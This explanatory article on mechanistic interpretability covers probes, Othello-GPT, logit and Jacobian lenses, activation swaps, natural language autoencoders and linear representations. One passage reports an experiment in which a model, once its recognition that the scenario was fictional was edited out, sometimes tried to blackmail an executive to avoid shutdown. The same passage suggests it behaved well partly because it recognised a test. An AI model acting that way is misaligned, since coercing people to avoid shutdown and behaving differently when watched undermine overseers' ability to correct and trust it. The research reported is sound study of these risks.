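# How neural networks represent concepts and which algorithms they compute

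## Neural networks, activations and the two questions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, most of them called weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and a training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the constants until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network translates a sentence or adds two numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover those steps by studying the numbers inside the network.

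Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value in a network, and they argue that the obstacle to a theory of learning is complexity rather than opacity. Complexity is surely a good part of the difficulty with large networks, but it can't be all of it, because people can disagree about what a network with only nine constants is doing.

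### From inputs to outputs

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer consists of many neurons that share the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Without the nonlinear function, stacked layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

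An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes internally for a given input. Unlike weights, which are fixed once training ends, activations change with each input.

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude use an architecture called the transformer, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the field's primary subject of study. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table (the embedding). From there each token position carries a running vector, hundreds of numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. No layer overwrites it. Each layer computes something from the current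 vector $h$ and adds the result back in:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The first term comes from attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. For the current token, a head scores each token so far, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. After "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are", not "is", so an attention head must bring the plural from "keys" to the position where the model predicts the verb. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate weight matrices determine where a head copies from and what it copies.

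The second term comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, an ordinary layer of neurons that processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. These are what people mean by neurons in a transformer.

After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the current position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To isolate this step, Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Its predictions depend only on the current token, so at best it approximates a table of which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a full-sized model, this direct path from embedding to unembedding still contributes one of the many terms that add up to the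 scores.

The additions make a transformer easier to analyse. The final vector is the embedding plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added, so (leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation) the score for any next word is a sum of contributions, one from each component. Two other properties make analysis harder. First, the individual entries of the residual stream have no privileged status. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour, so the 300th entry, for example, may have no meaning of its own. Second, the stream has far fewer entries than there are neurons adding to it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the entries by about a hundred to one. This is one reason to suspect superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions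 by giving them overlapping directions.

### A network with nine constants

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single weighted sum cannot compute it, which made it a standard teaching example; Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, present the usual version with two hidden ReLU neurons, after the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. One set of weights that works is

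$$a = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = a - 2b$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Neuron $a$ | Neuron $b$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This is the whole network and everything it does on these inputs, but its neurons can be interpreted in two ways. In the arithmetic interpretation, neuron $a$ counts the inputs that are on, neuron $b$ holds the excess over one, and the output subtracts that excess twice from the count. In the logical interpretation, any positive value means "true", so $a$ stands for "at least one input is on", $b$ for "both are on", and the output for "$a$ but not $b$". Both interpretations fit every row of the table, and examining the weights more closely will not show which is right.

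Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the extent of such ambiguity. They trained a slightly larger network on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and exhaustively enumerated explanations of how it worked. They found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was deleted. On average, there were about 536 ways to assign logic gates to the neurons in each sub-network. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that could represent the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

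There are so many explanations partly because the task has only four possible inputs, which constrain an explanation very little. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations that fit dropped, at least up to four gates. But the median number of gate-by-gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

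### Representation and algorithm

The disagreement over the small XOR network involves two questions. The first is which concept a given activation represents. A concept here is a human-understandable property of the input, the output or the situation, such as "is in French" or "at least one input is on". The second question is which algorithm transforms those representations into an output.

A much older framework helps to place both questions. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a 1982 book, the vision scientist David Marr argued that one has to understand any information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The level of computation covers what the register does and why. It adds, which is the right operation because shoppers expect that the order of the goods won't change the bill and that buying something and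 returning it will cost nothing. The level of algorithm covers how the register represents numbers and the procedure it uses to combine them. It might, for instance, represent them as decimal digits and add from the right with a carry. The level of implementation covers the physical parts, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds with a pencil using the register's procedure.

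Representation and algorithm share a level because each limits the other. For Marr, a representation is a system for making certain information explicit at the expense of other information. For example, a power of ten is easy to recognize in decimal, and a power of two is easy to recognize in binary. Long multiplication is manageable in either system but very hard in Roman numerals.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. At the top level, the task is known to be next-token prediction, because people chose it. Knowing the task is enough to make predictions about a model's behavior. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. Counting one by one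 would be about as accurate for 29 as for 30, so the errors also give a hint about the level below.

Inputs and outputs give only a hint of which algorithm connects them, as sorting shows. Given the list 4, 2, 3, 1, insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into place among those already sorted, passing through 2, 4 and then 2, 3, 4. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts the halves into 2, 4 and 1, 3, and interleaves them. Counting sort tallies how often each value occurs and writes the values out in order, without comparing any two numbers. All three return 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list of whole numbers too. A table of memorised answers would also agree with them on every list it covered.

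On an ordinary computer, running time can help distinguish sorting algorithms. For a thousand items, insertion sort can need 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 9,000. But a standard transformer sends every token through the same layers whatever the problem, so timing a single prediction reveals little about its algorithm. The reason to look inside is that the sorting methods have different intermediate states. Counting sort produces a tally partway through, which insertion sort and merge sort never do. There is also a practical reason. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical input–output behaviour may work in radically different ways, one by a robust method and the other by brittle shortcuts, and that the difference may surface only after deployment.

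Marr's levels are harder to separate in a neural network than in a cash register. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls them a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, because researchers have to choose where one level ends and the next begins, and justify that choice. This matters here because both questions are about the middle level, while the evidence comes mostly from the bottom level, from particular weights and activations. Marr urged "extreme caution" about the same inference in brain science, from recordings of neurons to claims about algorithms.

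### Changing activations on purpose

Researchers can intervene in a network as well as record its activations. Three kinds of intervention recur throughout the field, and the XOR network is small enough to show each of them by hand.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. With $b$ set to zero, the XOR network returns 0, 1, 1, 2. It fails only when both inputs are on, which suggests that $b$ handles that case. But with $b$ set to its average over the four rows, 0.25, the outputs become −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are all wrong. How much a component seems to matter therefore depends partly on the value that replaces its activation.

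In *activation patching*, an experimenter replaces an activation on one input with its value from another input and observes how the output changes. For example, if we run the network on (1, 0) but replace the value of $a$, which is 1, with its value on (1, 1), which is 2, the output changes from 1 to 2. The counting account predicts this change. The logical account predicts no change, because "at least one input is on" is true in both cases. But if any output above one half counts as "true", then 1 and 2 are the same answer, and the logical account is consistent with this swap and every other possible swap in the network. Whether the experiment rules out the logical account therefore depends on how we read the output, which the experiment can't determine.

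*Steering* adds a vector to the activations to change the network's behaviour. A vector that works for one input can give a meaningless result for another. For example, turning on the second input when the first is already on moves the pair $(a, b)$ from (1, 0) to (2, 1), a shift of (1, 1). Adding that shift by hand when the input is (1, 0) gives an output of 0, the same as turning on the second input. Adding it when the input is (0, 0) gives −1, which no real input produces, whereas turning on the second input would give 1.

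### Three working assumptions

Nobody can enumerate every possible explanation of a network with billions of weights, so researchers have to choose where to start. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Some researchers break the network into components and ask what role each one plays. Others start with a concept and search for the components that correspond to it. Both groups rely on assumptions that Simon and colleagues set out. Simon and colleagues note that many researchers hold these assumptions informally and that the field has no agreed definition of a mechanistic description.

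The first assumption is that a network encodes the state of internal variables in its activations, much as an adding machine holds a carry digit. Researchers usually call these encoded variables features. A weakness of this assumption is that an activation can contain information that nothing later in the network uses. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations, would still find that information.

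The second assumption is that successive layers transform and combine the features in circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections that produce particular behaviours. This would be false for a network whose computation was spread so evenly that no subset had a recognisable function. The XOR enumeration raises the opposite worry, that far too many subsets qualify as circuits.

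The third, and most ambitious, is that the circuits together implement algorithms that people can describe at some level. A network could instead use thousands of special-case rules, with no accurate description much shorter than the list of its weights.

Simon and colleagues add four more assumptions that often go unstated: features correspond to directions in the space of activations; features and circuits are located in particular places; each matters for only a small fraction of inputs; and complicated computations are built from simpler, modular ones. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, say the field's core hypotheses about representation and computation are "not yet rigorously proven". The assumptions can also fail separately. For example, a network might clearly represent whether a text is in French but use that information in a way we can't describe.

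## What shows that a network represents a concept

If someone can tell from a language model's activations whether a passage is in French, the activations carry information about the passage's language. This doesn't show that later layers use that information, or that the activations can misrepresent the language, for example by indicating French when the passage is Spanish. People often say that a model "represents" a concept when they have evidence only that its activations carry information about it.

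Philosophers care about whether a representation can be wrong because correlation alone doesn't allow for error. Smoke carries information about fire, for example, but smoke without fire isn't a false statement about fire. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) therefore proposes three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property: its activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

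In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb agrees with the plural subject "keys". The information criterion requires that a classifier can recover the subject's number from the activation just before the verb. The use criterion requires that erasing this information makes the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Misrepresentation requires that the activation could indicate a singular subject when the subject is plural, and that the model would then write "is". An experimenter can cause this error by editing the activation. Similar errors also occur without editing, since both people and language models sometimes produce "The key to the cabinets are".

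In that error, the activation may misrepresent the subject's number. Or it may correctly indicate that a plural noun is nearby, and the model uses it as an imperfect guide to the subject's number. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the disjunction problem. More decoding won't solve it, because one can redescribe any error as a correct indication of something broader.

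The neuron $b$ in the XOR network meets the criteria, although it can be wrong only if an experimenter changes it. Its activation shows exactly whether both inputs are on, and setting it to zero makes the output wrong only when they are. An experimenter can make $b$ wrong by setting it to 1 when the input is (1, 0). The output is then −1, which counts as "false", the same answer the network gives when both inputs are on. This is weak evidence because there are only two possible answers, so random damage would often give the same result. The same test gives much stronger evidence in a network with thousands of possible outputs, if the edit produces the specific output that would be correct if the false value were true.

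Showing that a network has a belief takes more than showing that it represents a concept. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require coherence and uniformity across subject matter as well as accuracy and use. Coherence requires, for example, that a classifier that labels "Paris is in France" as true label "Paris is not in France" as false. In earlier work, they found that classifiers trained to separate true from false statements often failed on negated ones, so the classifiers had learned to detect something other than truth.

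### Probes and why high accuracy can mislead

The standard test for information is the linear probe. For a yes-or-no concept such as "is in French", it has the form

$$P(\text{French} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

where $h$ is the activation vector. The researcher collects activations from passages whose language is known, adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ until the probabilities match the labels, and then measures accuracy on new passages. The network itself stays fixed. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of what activations contain, including syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

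A probe with high accuracy may have learned the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at each occurrence, and trained identical probes to predict those tags. Because the tags were random, a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on random tags.

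A linear probe on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy. Its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real tags and its accuracy on randomly assigned ones, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was about as accurate (97.3%), but its selectivity was only 4.5 points because it had memorised the random tags nearly as well as it had learned the real ones. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points), so it isn't obvious which layer represents parts of speech better.

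A selective probe can still find information that does not help the network do its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense never varied and so could not help with the answer. Probes still recovered the property, and much of that information came from the models' initial word vectors. In artificial data, probes recovered properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise.

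Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured directly whether a model uses a property. They took BERT, a Google language model, and deleted the directions from which a linear probe could read the property, repeating this until no linear probe could read it. Deleting part of speech, which probes had read with 92% accuracy, cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from about 94% to about 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions left it near 90%. Probes could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but deleting that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Overall, probe accuracy did not track how much BERT's predictions depended on a property.

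Neuroscientists face the same problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that experimenters can decode the category of an object a person sees from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. They list inferring that information is used from the fact that it can be decoded as one of several steps that each need their own evidence.

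### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly give the current colour of each disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as "D3", with no information about the rules or the board, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and tested the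 model on games with that opening, where the error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not far below the error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe stayed above 25% on the random network, so the probe couldn't have been computing the board by itself from traces of the moves.

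The researchers then altered the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one chosen square, repeating the edit in successive layers so that the model could not restore the old value. They compared the model's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result satisfies all three of Harding's criteria much more convincingly than XOR does, because the edited model misrepresented the actual game and its moves fitted the altered board almost perfectly.

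Neel Nanda soon found that the model stores the board linearly, although the failure of the earlier linear probes had seemed to show a complicated nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that a linear probe is more than 99% accurate in the later layers if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent ("mine" or "yours"). Adding a vector to the activations also changes a square in the model's board about as reliably as the original, more elaborate edits.

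A little algebra shows why the colours had been so hard to read. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is

$$c = m \times t$$

The relation $c = mt$ is exclusive-or again, written with plus and minus signs. If the activations contain $m$ along one direction and $t$ along another, no weighted sum of the two gives $c$, but a probe with a hidden layer can multiply them. The nonlinear probe was therefore doing part of the calculation itself. Labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" also makes sense for a model that predicts both players' moves, since a legal move always traps "yours" between "mine", whoever is playing.

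Whether a linear probe can read the board from the network's activations depends on which concept the probe is trained to find. A person watching the game could as naturally describe a disc as "mine" as "black", but the probe works only for "mine". A failed probe is therefore rather weak evidence that the information is missing. The result also matters for the linear representation hypothesis, the proposal that networks encode concepts as directions. The colour probes first looked like a counterexample, but the case later became one of the best-known in support of the hypothesis.

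### Letting the vocabulary supply the concepts

A probe finds only concepts that someone thought to label. In 2020, a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, proposed a way round this that is now called the logit lens. Since every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, one can take the vector partway through, $h_\ell$, and apply the unembedding $W_U$ as if the model had already finished:

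$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The result is a ranked list of words. The list often makes sense in late layers but is mostly fragments in early ones, because early layers don't have to use the same directions for a word as the output does. The tuned lens, from 2023, adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derive the correction from cause and effect instead. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts by measuring how a tiny change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final vector at that position and every later one. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records these effects. The researchers average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

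$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t \leq t'}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{(t')}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{logit lens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The superscripts mark token positions. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, so the activation would typically make the model more likely to output a high-ranking word, either immediately or later. Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

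The lenses differ most when the model must work out something that it doesn't output. On a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but gives only fragments before about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% onwards and misses the intermediate step because it is trained to predict the answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, explains that fitting a predictor, as the tuned lens does, picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept, including conclusions that later layers have yet to draw. The J-lens measures the effect of a tiny nudge, which isn't enough to set off that further processing.

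### The global workspace experiments

Gurnee and colleagues found that an activation usually contains only about 25 J-lens vectors to any notable degree. They define the J-space as the set of activations one can build by adding such a small number of J-lens vectors with positive weights. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, but they claim it has a special function, similar to the one described by global workspace theory. According to this theory from neuroscience, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store of limited capacity that many brain processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

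The researchers' main experimental tool is swapping one concept for another in the model's activations. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measure how much of each word's J-lens vector an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changes Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, though neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fits the substituted concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

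Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" vector simply contained some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Stronger evidence comes from a poem. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line, which ended "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

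To check whether the J-space was special, the researchers averaged activations to get concept vectors without using the lens. They split each vector into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, then swapped each part in two tasks. In one task, Sonnet 4.5 named something it had been told to think of, such as a sport, and in the other it answered two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming: new item among top five words | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
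|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the naming task and about 10–15% in the two-step questions. The naming results are less surprising than they seem, because J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that make the model output particular words. The two-step results are stronger evidence because the swapped word is not the one the model outputs.

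In a separate test, researchers checked whether many kinds of computation use the same vector. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" in the same way in every prompt changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. But across 16 questions of this type, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or its number concepts don't correspond to the tokens for number words.

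Experiments on a passage in Spanish most directly test how decodability relates to use. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But after the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages. A probe for "is in Spanish" would have succeeded in every task, even though the information it found mattered only in some.

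An empty J-lens readout doesn't show that information is missing or unused. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers had no effect. When the model was asked how many characters the line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

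These results complicate the question of whether a model represents a passage as French. After the swap, one part of Sonnet 4.5's activations represents the language incorrectly and controls the model's statements about it, while another part represents it correctly and controls which language the model writes in. Harding's criteria still apply, but to each part and each task separately.

Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. The heaviest removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions nearly unchanged. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

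The lens can also show things that a model doesn't write. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The readouts included "leverage" and "blackmail", and also "fake" and "fictional". Without edits, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional" and related words, it did so in 13. They conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The reviewer is more hesitant, because the edit also makes the model less likely to write those words. Explicit mentions of a test fell from 71% to 3%, and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next.

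### Replications and better lenses

The reviewer and two collaborators, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, replicated several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to compute the Jacobians. On some of the questions the reviewer examined, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, unlike in Sonnet 4.5. The reviewer accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but considers the J-space a rough approximation to it. A concept without a single-token name may not show up. For instance, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The reviewer recommends using the lens to generate hypotheses, but is less confident in using it to confirm them.

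The J-lens gives worse results on small, old models. The blog post *J-Lens* reports that on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested, even with the sample increased from 30 text sequences to 150. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next word, which they attribute to its purpose. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on a task chosen to suit it, so the method may well depend on properties that only larger models have.

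In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens found almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. *R-lens*, a later post, gives evidence that the lens fails, at least in open models. It suggests that errors build up as the calculation of derivatives passes backwards through many layers. The R-lens therefore treats certain nonlinear quantities, such as the divisor in layer normalisation, as constants in that calculation. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens not until layer 14. On the word "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranks it below 1,000th.

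The post also tested whether the models use the intermediate concept. In nearly all the models, removing the concept's R-lens vector reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing its J-lens vector did. The two smallest models showed no advantage for the R-lens in the readouts. These results don't prove that the early layers belong to a workspace, because "Japan" could be present and useful at layer 2 without being available to the wide range of computations that the theory requires.

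Another source of noise is that the J-lens gives every position in the sample equal weight, though some positions have very noisy derivatives. To reduce this noise, the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also includes the R-lens change and filters out spurious tokens. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens. All three lenses still produce lists of single tokens. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related.

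### Descriptions in plain language

Natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared error,

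$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser, AR the reconstructor and $z$ the description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from. Training directly from these copies was unstable and produced nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tuned both on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this fine-tuning, the descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and by the end of training they accounted for 60–80%.

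The method has led to at least one discovery that people could check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. So the researchers searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

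A fluent description may be partly invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions made plainly false claims about the text the model had read. One named a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty, though the general theme was usually right. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and they advise looking for such repetition.

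A description can have low reconstruction error and still contain invented claims, because training rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, true or not. The reconstructor is also a language model built from the same early layers, so it can presumably work out much of the activation from a good summary of the input, much as a powerful probe can learn a task that the network under study never performed. The description might then reveal more about the input text than about what the model was doing with it. Dubach (2026) also objects to the style, arguing in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because the initial examples came from asking Opus 4.5 to imagine a model's thoughts, and a penalty on drifting from that starting point preserved the voice. The tone of a description is therefore no evidence about the activation.

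Intervening on the activation gives a better test. Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the line suggested a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both descriptions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the verses were strange, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

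## Concepts as directions in activation space

Linear probes, J-lens vectors and the edits to Othello-GPT's board all treat a concept as a direction, a list of numbers that can be compared with an activation or added to it. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks themselves encode concepts this way. People use the name for at least three different claims, which *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) defines separately.

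The weakest claim is linear separability: some weighted sum of the activations tells French text from English. A stronger one concerns pairs of texts that differ only in language. It holds that changing the language always shifts the activation along one fixed direction $v$, though perhaps by different amounts:

$$h_{\text{French}} - h_{\text{English}} = \alpha v$$

The strongest claim is additivity, which requires $\alpha = 1$ for every pair. If additivity holds, one could build the activation for a French recipe by adding a "French" vector and a "recipe" vector to a common starting point.

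Suppose a network's activations have only two numbers. An English football report is at (0, 0), its French translation at (1, 0), and an English recipe at (0, 4). The position of the French recipe determines which claims hold.

| French recipe | Shift from English recipe | Separable? | One direction? | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −3) | Yes | No | No |
| (2, 4) | (2, 0) | Yes | Yes | No |
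| (1, 4) | (1, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, a probe that reads only the first number is always right. But adding the football shift to the English recipe gives (1, 4), where there is no French text. The probe would classify the text as French, but later layers might not treat it that way.

### From word analogies to a theorem

The idea became popular through word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig examined the word vectors learned by a recurrent network, an older kind of language model. They found that "apple" minus "apples" roughly equals "car" minus "cars", so one can solve analogies by arithmetic. For example, "king" − "man" + "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies, such as "see is to saw as return is to …", the best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time,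 while guessing almost never works. Mikolov and others designed the better-known word2vec models, also from 2013, partly to preserve these differences between vectors.

How well the arithmetic works depends heavily on the questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of one analogy test but under 30% of a larger one.

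Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connected such word pairs to probing and steering. Let $\lambda$ be a language model's final activation and $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector for word $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)}$, so

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

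If all such male–female pairs differ along one direction $g$, then $\lambda \cdot g$ measures gender for every pair. This linear probe needs no labelled texts. It also avoids a common error. If French texts were mostly about men, an ordinary probe for French could learn to detect men as well.

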